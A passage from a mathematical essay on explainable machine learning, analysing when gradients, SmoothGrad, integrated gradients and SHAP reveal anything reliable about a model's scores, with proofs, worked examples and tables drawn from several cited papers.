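The brackets ⟨ , ⟩ denote the dot product, and φ is a cut-off function that equals 1 at x₀ and 0 by the time x reaches the nearest sampled input. A sine is never larger than 1, so h differs from g by at most 1/k. But the slope of (1/k)·sin(kz) at z = 0 is 1 for every k. The added term therefore has gradient v at x₀, and

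∇h(x₀) = ∇g(x₀) + v = ∇f(x₀)

An arbitrarily small change in the scores is enough to produce any gradient at x₀. (The paper's appendix gives the result as ∇g(x₀), which is a slip, since the argument needs ∇f(x₀).)

The proof must also show that h stays within the limit α, but the printed version has a gap here. Away from x₀, the gradient of the wave is roughly v times a cosine, which falls from 1 to −1. If α = 1 and the slopes of f and g are 0.9 and −0.9, then v = 1.8, and a short distance from x₀ the slope of h reaches about −0.9 − 1.8 = −2.7. The cut-off φ cannot prevent this because the proof requires it to fall slowly compared with the wave.

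The theorem is still true, and the repair is easy to see with one feature. Let h rise with slope 0.9 up to a distance s on each side of x₀, then fall with slope −0.99 for a further 20s on each side, and then follow g. The difference between h and g grows to 1.8s in the first stretch and shrinks by 0.09 × 20s = 1.8s in the second, so the two functions meet again. Once its corners are slightly rounded, h has a continuous slope that stays within the limit. If s is small enough, h and g have the same score at every sampled input.

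With several features, a cut-off that falls very slowly does the same job. Let r be the distance from x to x₀, and let R be smaller than the distance to the nearest sampled input. Define

h(x) = g(x) + ψ(r)·⟨v, x − x₀⟩

where ψ(r) = η·ln(R/r) between the distance at which this equals 1 and r = R. Closer to x₀, ψ is 1, and beyond R it is 0. The gradient of h is then the sum of three parts:

- (1 − ψ)·∇g(x₀) + ψ·∇f(x₀), a weighted average of two gradients that are both shorter than α, so it is at most as long as the longer of them.
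- ∇g(x) − ∇g(x₀), which is small when R is small because the gradient of g is continuous.
- A term from the slope of ψ, whose length is at most r·|ψ′(r)|·‖v‖ = η·‖v‖.

If R and η are small enough, the total stays below α, again after rounding the corners of ψ. So h is in the class, and it matches the gradient of f at x₀ and the scores of g on the sample.

The earlier version of the paper linked its gradient results to the observation that image classifiers trained to resist small changes in the input often have interpretable gradients, while ordinary classifiers have noisy ones. One of its examples was work on 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output changes by at most as much as the input. The theorem only partly supports this link, because limiting the size of a network's gradient does not make the gradient informative. If the gradients of these networks are informative, training must also have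 made the gradients change slowly, or the user must know something else about the networks.

### Why a limit on how fast the gradient changes is enough

Now suppose that every function in the class also satisfies

‖∇g(x) − ∇g(y)‖ ≤ β·‖x − y‖

for a known β. The wave and the slow cut-off no longer work, because both change the gradient by a fixed amount within an arbitrarily small distance.

To see what the user learns, write the change in g between x₀ and x as the integral of its slope along the line between them:

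g(x) − g(x₀) = ∫₀¹ ⟨∇g(x₀ + t(x − x₀)), x − x₀⟩ dt

At the point a fraction t of the way along, the gradient differs from ∇g(x₀) by at most β·t·r, where r = ‖x − x₀‖. Replacing the gradient by ∇g(x₀) throughout therefore causes an error of at most ∫₀¹ β·t·r² dt, which gives

|g(x) − g(x₀) − ⟨∇g(x₀), x − x₀⟩| ≤ β·r²/2

All functions in F_explain have the same score and gradient at x₀, so they have the same tangent there, and each must stay within β·r²/2 of that tangent.

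It remains to find a function in F_predict that leaves this band. A linear function with the right score at x₀ and a different gradient w will do, provided that w is shorter than α. Its distance from the tangent is |⟨w − ∇f(x₀), x − x₀⟩|, which grows in proportion to r in any fixed direction where it isn't zero. The half-width of the band grows only with r², so close to x₀ the linear function is outside the band. This happens on a region with positive volume, and a random sample has a positive chance of including an input from that region. The gradient is therefore informative. (Günther and colleagues mostly use a mirror image of f instead of a linear function, and treat a zero gradient as a separate case.)

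How much the user learns depends on β. The table shows the range of scores that remain possible at various distances from x₀, assuming one feature, a score and slope of 0 at x₀, and α = 1. The slope can grow from 0 at rate β until it reaches 1, so the user learns less when β is large.

| Distance from x₀ | Score known | Score and slope known, β = 1 | Score and slope known, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
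| 0.1 | ±0.1 | ±0.005 | ±0.095 |
| 0.5 | ±0.5 | ±0.125 | ±0.495 |
| 1 | ±1 | ±0.5 | ±0.995 |
| 10 | ±10 | ±9.5 | ±9.995 |

With β = 1, the slope nearly determines the score at a distance of 0.1, while with β = 100 it narrows the range of possible scores by only 5%. It counts as informative in both cases, and Günther and colleagues leave the question of how informative it is to later research.

Each continuously differentiable function whose gradient changes at a limited rate has its own β, but the user has to know its value to work out how wide the band is. A provider could disclose a β that holds around x₀ along with the gradient, which would make the gradient informative even when the class itself has only the limit α.

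ReLU networks have no such β, since their gradients jump where two linear pieces meet. Whether their gradients are informative depends on whether the user knows where the pieces are. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is informative for piecewise linear functions on a known grid with bounded coefficients, because the gradient at a point holds throughout its cell, and the user knows the cell's borders. If the pieces can be anywhere and arbitrarily small, a tiny piece around x₀ can have any slope, and the gradient is again uninformative. A network of fixed size may not have enough units to add such a piece, so this argument does not settle what a gradient reveals to someone who knows the exact architecture.

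### Polynomials

Polynomials are about as smooth as functions can be, but without a limit on the degree the gradient is fully uninformative for them too. Given any polynomial g in F_predict, let v again be the difference between the gradients of f and g at x₀, and define

h(x) = g(x) + ⟨v, x − x₀⟩ · Πᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖²/‖x₀ − xᵢ‖²

The product has one factor for each sampled input and is 0 at all of them, so h and g have the same scores on the sample. At x₀ every factor is 1 and the dot product is 0, so the score there is unchanged and the gradient changes by exactly v. The added term has degree 2n + 1, so larger samples require higher-degree polynomials.

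If the user knows limits on the degree and the coefficients, the gradient and its rate of change are bounded on a bounded set of inputs. The band around the tangent then has a known width, and Günther and colleagues conclude that the gradient is informative.

Under the present definition, a limit on the degree is enough by itself. Suppose the user knows that f is a quadratic function of one feature, and that its score and slope are both 0 at x = 0. Then f(x) = c·x² for some unknown c. The score at x = 1 can still be anything, so a single sampled input shows no effect of the explanation. But the score at x = 2 must be four times the score at x = 1, whereas the prediction alone would allow any pair of scores. This illustrates why the definition considers samples of several inputs and requires an effect only when n is large enough.

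### What a user with a prior can learn

These results all concern what the user can rule out with certainty, but people usually reason about what is likely. Someone who sees a slope of 1 at x₀ may accept that f could start decreasing just past x₀, but think it unlikely. If the user has a prior (a probability distribution over functions), the gradient can greatly change the probabilities of different patterns without excluding any of them.

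A Gaussian process makes this precise. It is a distribution over functions for which the scores at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The gradient of such a process is also a Gaussian process (*Scaling Gaussian Process Regression with Full Derivative Observations*, 2025). *Fast Gaussian Processes under Monotonicity Constraints* (Zhang, Everink and Jørgensen, 2025) gives the formulas for predicting scores from known scores and slopes together. It also fits the function sin(2πt) + 2t from four of its values, then adds its slope at four points. The second fit follows the function more closely and has a narrower range of uncertainty.

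The following calculation is added here and does not come from any of these papers. Take one feature and a prior with mean 0, and let the covariance between f(s) and f(t) be the squared exponential kernel with unit variance and unit length scale:

k(s, t) = exp(−(s − t)²/2)

Differentiating the kernel gives the covariances that involve the slope. The slope f′(0) has variance 1, is uncorrelated with f(0), and has covariance t·exp(−t²/2) with f(t). Conditioning on a normal variable with variance 1 reduces the variance of f(t) by the square of their covariance, so

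- given f(0), the variance of f(t) is 1 − exp(−t²);
- given f(0) and f′(0), it is 1 − (1 + t²)·exp(−t²).

| Distance t from the explained input | Variance given f(0) | Variance given f(0) and f′(0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00995 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.0265 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.264 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.908 |

At a distance of 0.5, the slope removes 88% of the variance that remained after the prediction. If f(0) = 0, for instance, the user can be 95% confident that f(0.5) is between −0.92 and 0.92. Learning that f′(0) = 1 narrows the 95% range to between 0.12 and 0.76, so the user can be fairly sure that the score rises. At a distance of 2, the slope removes little of the remaining variance.

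The result holds even though this prior allows a wide range of functions. According to *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026), the squared exponential kernel is universal, so functions built from it can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes. *Posterior consistency of Gaussian process prior for nonparametric binary regression* links this property to the prior's support, which then contains every continuous function on the region. This means that f has a positive probability of staying within any given distance of any such function.

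The calculation is also consistent with the theorem. After the user learns f(0) and f′(0), the scores at any finite set of other inputs still have a normal distribution that covers every combination of values. The gradient makes many patterns very improbable but none impossible, so it is uninformative by the definition of Günther and colleagues.

The prior acts as a soft version of the limit β. Under this kernel, the second derivative at any given input has a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the chance that it exceeds 10 in size is less than one in a hundred million. The detours in the proofs need much larger second derivatives because they reverse the slope over a tiny distance, so they remain possible but have almost no probability under the prior.

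A user whose prior allows rougher functions would learn less from the slope. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* argues that universality is little help in choosing a kernel, because every commonly used kernel has it. The squared exponential kernel is unusual in producing infinitely differentiable functions. The Matérn kernel of smoothness 3/2 produces much rougher ones. With this kernel and the same variance and length scale, the variance at 0.5 is 0.384 given the score and 0.251 given the score and the slope. The slope removes 35% of the variance, compared with 88% under the squared exponential kernel. How much a gradient reveals therefore depends on an assumption about smoothness in the probabilistic setting too, and a user who assumes too much smoothness will be too confident.

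Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, also take a probabilistic approach. They measure the value of an explanation by how much it improves the expected outcome of a decision, such as whether a doctor should order a biopsy. They prove that an ideal Bayesian agent who already has the features and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because in their setting the explanation is a function of the features and the prediction and so adds no information. They conclude that explanations can help only people who fall short of this ideal, for instance by failing to use all the information in the features.

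That proof does not cover a user who is unsure about f. A gradient depends on how f behaves around x₀, so someone who does not know f cannot work it out from x₀ and f(x₀). The general idea of Guo and colleagues still applies if the unknown quantity is the score at another input. If the user must guess f(0.5) and the penalty is the squared error, the expected penalty of the best guess equals the variance of f(0.5) given what the user knows. Under the squared exponential prior, learning the slope lowers this variance from 0.221 to 0.0265, so the value of the explanation is about 0.195.

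Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be useful heuristics, for example in exploring data or debugging code when an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. They are concerned with high-risk uses, where people need reliable conclusions. They mention replacing certainty with high probability as future research, in connection with users who receive many explanations, but do not develop the idea.

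Whether certainty is the right standard depends largely on where the user's prior comes from. A developer who can query f can test how smooth the model is by comparing the tangent with actual scores near many inputs. An applicant who has been refused a loan usually can't, and may also have reason to distrust the bank, which could mislead applicants by using a model in which small local changes to the function produce convenient gradients. Such an applicant has little basis for a prior that favours smooth functions, so the result about certainty describes their situation better.

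## Do the gradient's limits carry over to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients?

Günther and colleagues remark that many of their impossibility results carry over to any explanation that can be "derived from the raw gradient". They list SmoothGrad and integrated gradients (IG) as gradient variants but give no proof for either. The remark is correct for explanations that use only the gradient at the explained input. SmoothGrad and IG also use gradients at other inputs, so they need separate arguments.

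If the user knows no limit on the length of f's gradient, SmoothGrad and IG are as uninformative as the raw gradient. If the user does know a limit, the raw gradient is still fully uninformative, but SmoothGrad and IG are not. The arguments for these claims do not come from the cited papers.

### Explanations that use the gradient at one input

Suppose a method computes its explanation from x₀, f(x₀) and ∇f(x₀) alone. Two functions with the same score and gradient at x₀ then get the same explanation, so the explanation rules out only functions that the score and gradient already rule out. If the score and gradient at x₀ rule out no pattern of scores on other inputs, neither does the explanation.

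The argument above covers the signs of the partial derivatives, a list of the three features with the largest derivatives, a rounded gradient, and gradient times input. Günther and colleagues say only that they believe many of their results still hold when the user sees just the largest entry of the gradient. The argument proves this for the negative results.

Positive results do not transfer in this way, because processing the gradient can destroy information. If the user knows that f is linear, the gradient determines f completely. But at x₀ = (0, 0), gradient times input is (0, 0) for every f, so it gives no information about f.

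### When nothing limits the gradient

Suppose the user knows only that f is continuously differentiable. The possible inputs form a closed, bounded and convex set, and the data have positive density throughout it. Convexity keeps the line from the baseline to x₀ inside the set. As in the proofs for the raw gradient, let g be any function with the same score as f at x₀, and draw a random sample of other inputs. We want a function h that has the same scores as g on the sample but the same explanation as f.

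For IG with at least two features, the line from the baseline x′ to x₀ has probability zero. With probability 1, some thin tube around it therefore contains no sampled input. Let φ be a smooth function that equals 1 close to the line and 0 outside the tube, and define

h(x) = g(x) + φ(x)·⟨c, x − x₀⟩

The added term is 0 at x₀ and at every sampled input, so h has the right score at x₀ and matches g on the sample. On the line, the gradient of h is ∇g(x) + c. The average gradient along the line therefore changes by c, and the attribution of feature i changes by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·cᵢ. To give h the same attributions as f, choose

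cᵢ = (IGᵢ(f) − IGᵢ(g)) / (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

If xᵢ = x′ᵢ, IG assigns feature i an attribution of 0 for every function, so we can set cᵢ to 0. Since g was arbitrary, IG does not rule out any pattern.

For example, let f = 2x₁ and g = 2x₂, with x₀ = (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). IG gives (2, 0) for f and (0, 2) for g, so c = (2, −2) and

h(x) = 2x₂ + φ(x)·2(x₁ − x₂)

This function equals 2x₁ in a narrow strip around the diagonal and 2x₂ away from it. Integrated gradients along the diagonal gives all the credit to feature 1, but every sampled score comes from outside the strip, where the function depends only on feature 2.

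With only one feature, sampled inputs can lie on the line, so the tube does not work. But IG then equals f(x₀) − f(x′), so a narrow bump around the baseline is enough to give h the right score.

For SmoothGrad, suppose the noise ξ has a smooth density p and never takes x₀ + ξ outside the set of inputs. (Gaussian noise sometimes leaves any bounded set, so the argument needs a version that falls smoothly to 0 before the edge.) With infinitely many copies, SmoothGrad is the integral of ∇f(x₀ + ξ)·p(ξ), and integrating by parts gives

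SmoothGrad(x₀) = −∫ f(x₀ + ξ)·∇p(ξ) dξ

SmoothGrad is therefore a weighted integral of scores. For Gaussian noise, this result is Stein's lemma. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) uses the lemma to prove that SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree.

Adding a narrow bump to g around x₀ + ξ changes SmoothGrad by roughly −∇p(ξ) times the volume of the bump. The vectors ∇p(ξ) cannot all be perpendicular to one direction, because p would then be constant along that direction, which is impossible for noise confined to a bounded set. With d features, one can therefore place d bumps, all away from x₀ and the sampled inputs, that change SmoothGrad in d independent directions. Choosing suitable heights for these bumps makes g's SmoothGrad equal to f's without changing any score on the sample, so SmoothGrad is fully uninformative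 for this class.

### When the gradient has a known limit

Suppose the user also knows that the gradient of f is shorter than α everywhere. Günther and colleagues proved that the raw gradient is still fully uninformative. But the bumps and tubes may be too steep to satisfy this bound, and for IG no change to the construction can always fix this.

Completeness is the reason. The attributions add up to f(x₀) − f(x′), and the user knows f(x₀), so the total reveals f(x′). Scores change by less than α per unit of distance, so every function that IG leaves possible satisfies

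|h(x) − f(x′)| ≤ α·‖x − x′‖

The prediction alone does not determine the score at the baseline. For instance, adding a small linear term to f can produce a function g that respects the limit and has the right score at x₀, but differs from f by Δ at x′. Within a distance of Δ/(2α) of the baseline, the scores of g are too far from f(x′) to satisfy the inequality. A random sample has a positive chance of including an input from that region, so IG is informative even with a sample of one.

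The table shows what the user learns in a case with one feature and α = 1. The explained input is 0, with a score of 0, and the baseline is 1, with a score of 0.5.

| Input | Possible scores given the prediction | Possible scores given the prediction and IG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

IG narrows the range a great deal near the baseline and not at all near the explained input.

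The baseline also has to lie where data occur. Suppose every real input is within 0.1 of the explained input 0, the baseline is 5, and the score at the baseline is 1. The baseline score then limits the score at the input 0.1 only to between −3.9 and 5.9, while the prediction had already limited it to between −0.1 and 0.1. An all-black baseline for photographs could have the same problem, since few real photographs are close to black.

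This argument uses only the total, not how IG divides it among the features. The functions 2x₁ and 2x₂ have the same scores at (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the total does not distinguish them. Even if the user knows that the gradient's length is below 2.5, the function h from that example can still satisfy this bound, provided φ falls as slowly as the logarithmic cut-off used for the raw gradient. An attribution of (2, 0) is therefore consistent with every sampled score coming from 2x₂.

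SmoothGrad is informative for a different reason. If every possible input is within ρ of some sampled input, two functions that respect the limit α and agree on the sample differ by at most 2αρ anywhere. SmoothGrad is a weighted integral of scores, so the two functions' SmoothGrad vectors must also be close. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, they differ by at most about 1.6·αρ/σ.

Adding a small linear term ⟨w, x − x₀⟩ to f gives a function g that has the same score as f at x₀ but whose SmoothGrad differs by w. If ρ is small enough, no function can have both the scores of g on the sample and the SmoothGrad of f, so SmoothGrad excludes that pattern of scores. A large enough random sample has a positive chance of being this dense, which is all the definition of informativeness requires.

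If no score changes by more than 0.01, SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 changes by at most 0.08. The raw gradient has no such bound, because adding a tiny wave to the scores can change it completely.

### How much this helps a user

Querying f once at the baseline gives all the information that the sum of the IG attributions does. It also takes less computation, since IG needs gradients at many points along the line from the baseline to the input.

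The baseline score may have little to do with the user's question. In the credit example, IG gives (1, 0.5) at (2, 1), so the applicant can work out that someone at (0, 0) scores 0. Suppose the applicant also knows that the gradient is shorter than 1.2 and asks about slightly higher savings, at (2, 1.1). The current score of 1.5 limits the answer to between 1.38 and 1.62, while the baseline score limits it only to between −2.74 and 2.74. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general result about how complete and linear methods fail on local questions.

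For SmoothGrad, the argument requires a very dense sample. With ten features that each range from 0 to 1, it takes almost 4 billion inputs to put every possible input within 0.1 of a sampled one. The definition allows this because it sets no upper limit on the sample size. Much smaller samples are enough in special cases. For example, if the SmoothGrad vector is almost as long as α, f must rise at nearly the maximum rate almost everywhere around x₀, which restricts even a single score.

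Computers also approximate both integrals with a finite sum of gradients, which removes the guarantee. Günther and colleagues show that in every class where one gradient is fully uninformative, any finite number of gradients is too. The same kind of repair works for sums. Any g within the limit can be changed slightly around each point where the computer takes a gradient, to match f's gradient there. The changed function has the same computed IG or SmoothGrad as f, the same scores as g on the sample, and a gradient shorter than α.

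The user therefore needs to know how accurate the sum is. For IG, they can check whether the attributions add up to f(x₀) − f(x′), but this requires the baseline score f(x′), which IG was supposed to provide.

These results cover only what a user can conclude with certainty, which is a strict standard. A user whose prior favours smooth functions can learn more from SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, as with the raw gradient.

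### SmoothGrad is the gradient of a blurred function

Define f_σ(x) as the average of f(x + ξ) over Gaussian noise ξ with standard deviation σ in each feature. The function f_σ is a blurred version of f. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, prove that

SmoothGrad(x) = ∇f_σ(x)

SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies gives the exact gradient of f_σ rather than f, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives.

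Blurring limits how fast the gradient can change. If f is α-Lipschitz, the rate of change of SmoothGrad in a direction w of length 1 is

E[∇f(x + ξ)·⟨w, ξ⟩]/σ²

Its length is at most α·E|⟨w, ξ⟩|/σ². The average absolute value of a normal variable with standard deviation σ is √(2/π)·σ, so the limit is √(2/π)·α/σ, or about 0.8·α/σ. The function α·|x| reaches this limit at 0.

Agarwal and colleagues state a smaller limit, 0.5·α/σ, but the function |x| is a counterexample. Their proof equates the integral of the absolute difference between two densities with the total variation distance, but the integral is twice that distance. Correcting this error gives α/σ, which is valid but slightly higher than necessary. Their conclusion that SmoothGrad is Lipschitz, with a constant that does not depend on the number of features, still holds.

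Wang and colleagues give a limit that does not require α. If the score always lies between −F and F, SmoothGrad changes at a rate of at most 2F/σ². With F = 1 and σ = 0.1, this limit is 200, which is lower than 0.8·α/σ only if α is above 25. They also give a noise level above which their limit for SmoothGrad is lower than their limit for the raw gradient. That comparison relies on a false theorem, which states that the gradient of a Lipschitz function changes at a limited rate. The function |x| is a counterexample because it is Lipschitz, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at 0.

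Blurring also moves the function away from f. Since f changes by at most α per unit of distance,

|f_σ(x) − f(x)| ≤ α·E‖ξ‖ ≤ ασ√d

More noise lowers the limit on how fast SmoothGrad changes and raises the limit on this gap. The table shows both limits for α = 1 and d = 100.

| σ | Fastest possible change in SmoothGrad | Largest possible gap between f_σ and f |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 80 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 1 |
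| 1 | 0.8 | 10 |

The gap can be much smaller than the values in the table. It is 0 if f is linear and at most about 0.08 at σ = 0.1 if f depends on only one feature. A function that rises in every direction from x₀, such as the distance to x₀, comes very close to the worst case.

The job-tenure part of the credit score, min(x₁, 1), shows both effects. Its slope is 1 for an applicant with 0.95 years in the job and 0 for one with 1.05 years. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives slopes of 0.69 and 0.31, which brings the two explanations closer together, but f has neither of these slopes anywhere. At one year, the blurred function is 0.96, while the true value is 1.

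Combining the two limits does not guarantee a good prediction of f. With σ = 0.1, the gradient of f_σ changes at a rate of at most 8, so at a distance r from x₀, f_σ is within 4r² of its tangent. At a distance of 0.1, the tangent's error is at most 0.04, while the Lipschitz limit alone allows a change of 0.1. But the tangent approximates f_σ, and with 100 features f_σ can differ from f by up to 1 at both x₀ and the nearby input.

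No other noise level makes this combination useful. The tangent contributes an error of up to 0.4·αr²/σ, and the gaps at the two inputs contribute at least 1.6·ασ to the bound, even with one feature. These add up to a bound of at least 1.6·αr for every σ, which is worse than the αr the user already knew. SmoothGrad can still exclude some patterns of scores, as shown above, but the user cannot work out from these two limits what will happen at a particular nearby input.

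Since SmoothGrad is continuous, it is also subject to the recourse theorem of Fokkema and colleagues, which covers IG as well.

### Does smoothing make explanations of images more stable?

The gradient of an image classifier can change greatly between nearly identical images. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made changes to photographs that a person would hardly notice, but that made each explanation resemble that of a different photograph. For instance, they made the explanation for a picture of a dog look like the one for a picture of a cat. They found these changes by minimising the distance to the target explanation plus a penalty for changing the network's output.

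They tried six explanation methods on 100 images each, including the gradient, gradient times input and IG. The classification never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. By completeness, IG attributions with a fixed baseline keep the same total if the output is unchanged. The manipulation therefore changed how IG divided nearly the same total among the pixels. This fits the example of 2x₁ and 2x₂, in which the total was informative but its division was not.

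Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to the curvature of the surfaces on which the network's output is constant. A ReLU network has sharp bends, which they round off by replacing each ReLU with a softplus unit:

softplus(z) = (1/s)·ln(1 + e^(s·z))

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU with a parameter s that sets how sharply it bends. A large s gives almost a ReLU, and a small s gives a gentler bend. "Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" proves that, along a surface where a softplus network's output is constant, the direction of the gradient changes by at most a constant times s times the distance travelled, provided the gradient does not become too short. For a single ReLU unit, the paper also proves that SmoothGrad with a particular bell-shaped noise equals the gradient of the softplus version. For deeper networks, it shows only by experiment that the two methods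 give similar pictures.

In their experiments, both kinds of smoothing made explanations much harder to manipulate, even when the attack targeted the smoothed explanation directly. Softplus smoothing is faster because it needs only one gradient, while SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50.

Wang and colleagues ran similar attacks on three image datasets, with up to 1,000 images from each. They allowed changes of 2 to 16 grey levels per pixel value. On most measures, SmoothGrad changed less than the raw gradient or integrated gradients.

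The mathematical limits do not explain this success. No two SmoothGrad vectors can differ by more than 2α, so a limit of 0.8·α/σ per unit of distance adds a constraint only when the inputs are less than 2.5σ apart. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.15, that distance is 0.375. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by a quarter of a grey level already moves the image by about 0.38, and changing each by 2 grey levels moves it by about 3. The experiments are therefore evidence about the particular networks and attacks tested, and a better attack might succeed.

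Agarwal and colleagues tested small neural networks on one simulated dataset and two real ones, about company bankruptcies and online shopping. They compared the explanation of each test input with those of ten slightly perturbed neighbours. As the number of noisy copies grew, the largest difference approached zero, and SmoothGrad levelled off at about 200 copies. The comparison did not include the raw gradient, so it does not show how much of the stability came from smoothing. Their networks also used ELU units, which bend more gently than ReLUs.

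The number of copies matters because SmoothGrad is random in practice. With n independent copies, its typical error is at most α/√n, or about 0.14·α for 50 copies. Two identical applicants could therefore get noticeably different explanations if the bank drew new noise for each. Using the same noise for everyone would prevent this.

### Stability when someone retrains the model

In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) study a different kind of stability: how much an explanation changes when the network is trained on different data. They prove one upper bound on this change for the raw gradient and another for SmoothGrad. The SmoothGrad bound falls as the noise level σ grows, but more slowly than 1/σ. It goes to infinity as σ approaches 0, even though SmoothGrad then approaches the raw gradient. The SmoothGrad bound is therefore the lower of the two only when σ is large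 enough, and comparing upper bounds does not show which method's explanations change less.

Their experiments give direct evidence. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of a million ImageNet photographs, then explained both networks' outputs on the same test images. Each smoothed explanation used 100 noisy copies of the image, with noise set to 15% of the range of pixel values. The table shows two measures of agreement between the networks' explanations. Structural similarity is a standard measure of how alike two pictures look, and top-pixel overlap is the number of pixels in both networks' top 500 divided by the number in at least one. "Smoothed IG" averages IG over noisy copies of the input.

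| Method | Structural similarity | Top-pixel overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.163 | 0.061 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.227 | 0.122 |
| IG | 0.270 | 0.085 |
| Smoothed IG | 0.326 | 0.163 |

Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap, but it remained low. An overlap of 0.122 means that the two networks share only about 110 of their top 500 pixels. For two networks of different designs, a Swin Transformer and a ConvNeXt, smoothing raised the top-pixel overlap for both raw gradients and IG, but it left the structural similarity of the raw gradients unchanged and lowered that of IG from 0.268 to 0.242.

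Smoothing cannot remove a real difference between models. For the models f = x₁ and f = x₂, SmoothGrad gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) at every noise level, the same as the raw gradient.

Ye and Farnia also measure the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed explanations, which they call fidelity. They prove that this distance is at most a constant times σ√d, and in their experiments it grew steadily with σ. They recommend less smoothing for debugging a particular network and more for discovering patterns in the world that the network has learned.

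This measure uses the raw gradient as the correct answer. But Han and colleagues showed that the two methods match the slopes of f in neighbourhoods of different sizes. A large distance between the two explanations means that the slopes of f vary within the wider neighbourhood. That distance is an error only if the user wanted to know about the smaller neighbourhood.

### Smoothing the model as well as the explanation

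The gap between f and f_σ would not matter if the bank used f_σ to make its decisions, because SmoothGrad would then be the raw gradient of the model in use. With α = 1 and σ = 0.1, this gradient changes at a rate of at most 8, so the positive theorem of Günther and colleagues applies. An applicant could predict the new score at a distance of 0.1 to within 0.04, compared with 0.1 from the Lipschitz limit alone.

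*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) takes this approach with a different kind of noise. The method makes many copies of the input, keeps each feature with a fixed probability and otherwise sets it to 0, then averages the classifier's outputs. The averaged classifier is Lipschitz with respect to removing features, and the explanation describes this classifier. The stability guarantee therefore covers changes in which features are present, not small changes in their values. Smoothing the model in either way makes each prediction require more computation and can change the model's decisions.

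Another option is to train a smoother network from the start. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) derives an upper limit on a network's second derivatives from its weights and activation functions. The second derivative of a softplus unit is at most s/4, so a smaller s gives a lower limit if the weights are similar in size. Wang and colleagues instead penalize curvature during training, and report more robust explanations without a significant loss of accuracy.

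In both cases the raw gradient describes the network people use and needs no averaging. But the gradient is informative in the strict sense only if the bank also discloses a limit on how fast it changes.

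## Can integrated gradients and SHAP be less reliable than the plain gradient?

People often read an attribution as a prediction of what would happen if a feature changed a little. Günther and colleagues describe a doctor who treats SHAP values as a guide to how a patient would fare if someone acted on the highlighted feature. Integrated gradients (IG) and SHAP can be worse than the gradient for such predictions, even though they use more of the function. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the function class is rich enough, no complete and linear method lets its reader answer questions about small changes more reliably than by guessing.

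### Using an explanation as a hypothesis test

The theorem concerns a feature j and a neighbourhood in which that feature stays within δ of its value in the explained input. The reader wants to test a null hypothesis against an alternative about how f behaves there. Bilodeau and colleagues consider two tasks. In the recourse task, the reader asks whether f increases or decreases with the feature. In the spurious-feature task, the reader asks whether f is constant in the feature or varies significantly, for example to check whether an image classifier relies on a watermark.

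A test is a rule h that takes the attribution and returns the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. One such rule rejects "f is constant in income" whenever the attribution of income is further than 0.1 from zero. If Φ(f) is the attribution of f at the explained input, the quality of the test is given by two numbers:

- Specificity is the smallest value of 1 − h(Φ(f)) over all functions f for which the null hypothesis is true.
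- Sensitivity is the smallest value of h(Φ(f)) over all functions f for which the alternative is true.

A perfect test has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. Someone who ignores the explanation and rejects with probability q gets a specificity of 1 − q and a sensitivity of q, which add up to 1, so a test is better than guessing only if their sum exceeds 1. Both scores are worst cases over the function class, so a rule that wrongly rejects every time for even one function has a specificity of 0, however well it does on the others.

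### Opposite slopes with the same attribution

Suppose f has one feature, the explained input is 0 and the baseline is 3. One possible f has slope 1 from −1 to 1 and slope −0.5 from 1 to 3, so it rises from 0 at the input to 1 and then falls back to 0 at the baseline. Another has the opposite slopes, −1 and then 0.5, over the same intervals.

Both functions equal 0 at the input and at the baseline. With one feature, completeness requires the attribution to be f(0) − f(3), so IG and baseline SHAP give 0 in both cases. A test based on this attribution rejects with the same probability for both functions, even though a small increase in the feature raises one function's output and lowers the other's. The gradient is 1 for the first function and −1 for its mirror image, so it distinguishes them.

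Changing the slope beyond 1 produces other attributions without affecting f near the input:

| Slope from −1 to 1 | Slope from 1 to 3 | Attribution at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 |

The function can rise, fall or stay flat near the input whether the attribution is 0 or 1, so the attribution is not enough to answer either the recourse question or the spurious-feature question.

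These functions are all simple. A ReLU network with three hidden units can represent the first, x − 1.5·max(0, x − 1). The job-tenure part of the credit score is just as simple, and IG gives it an attribution of 1 where it is flat.

### The theorem

The general proof uses functions that are sums of one-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. For these, completeness and linearity leave only one possible attribution,

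Φⱼ(f) = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

where X is drawn from the baseline distribution. Choose any behaviour for fⱼ within δ of xⱼ, and let fⱼ be constant beyond that. Then add c·w(t), where

w(t) = max(0, |t − xⱼ| − δ)

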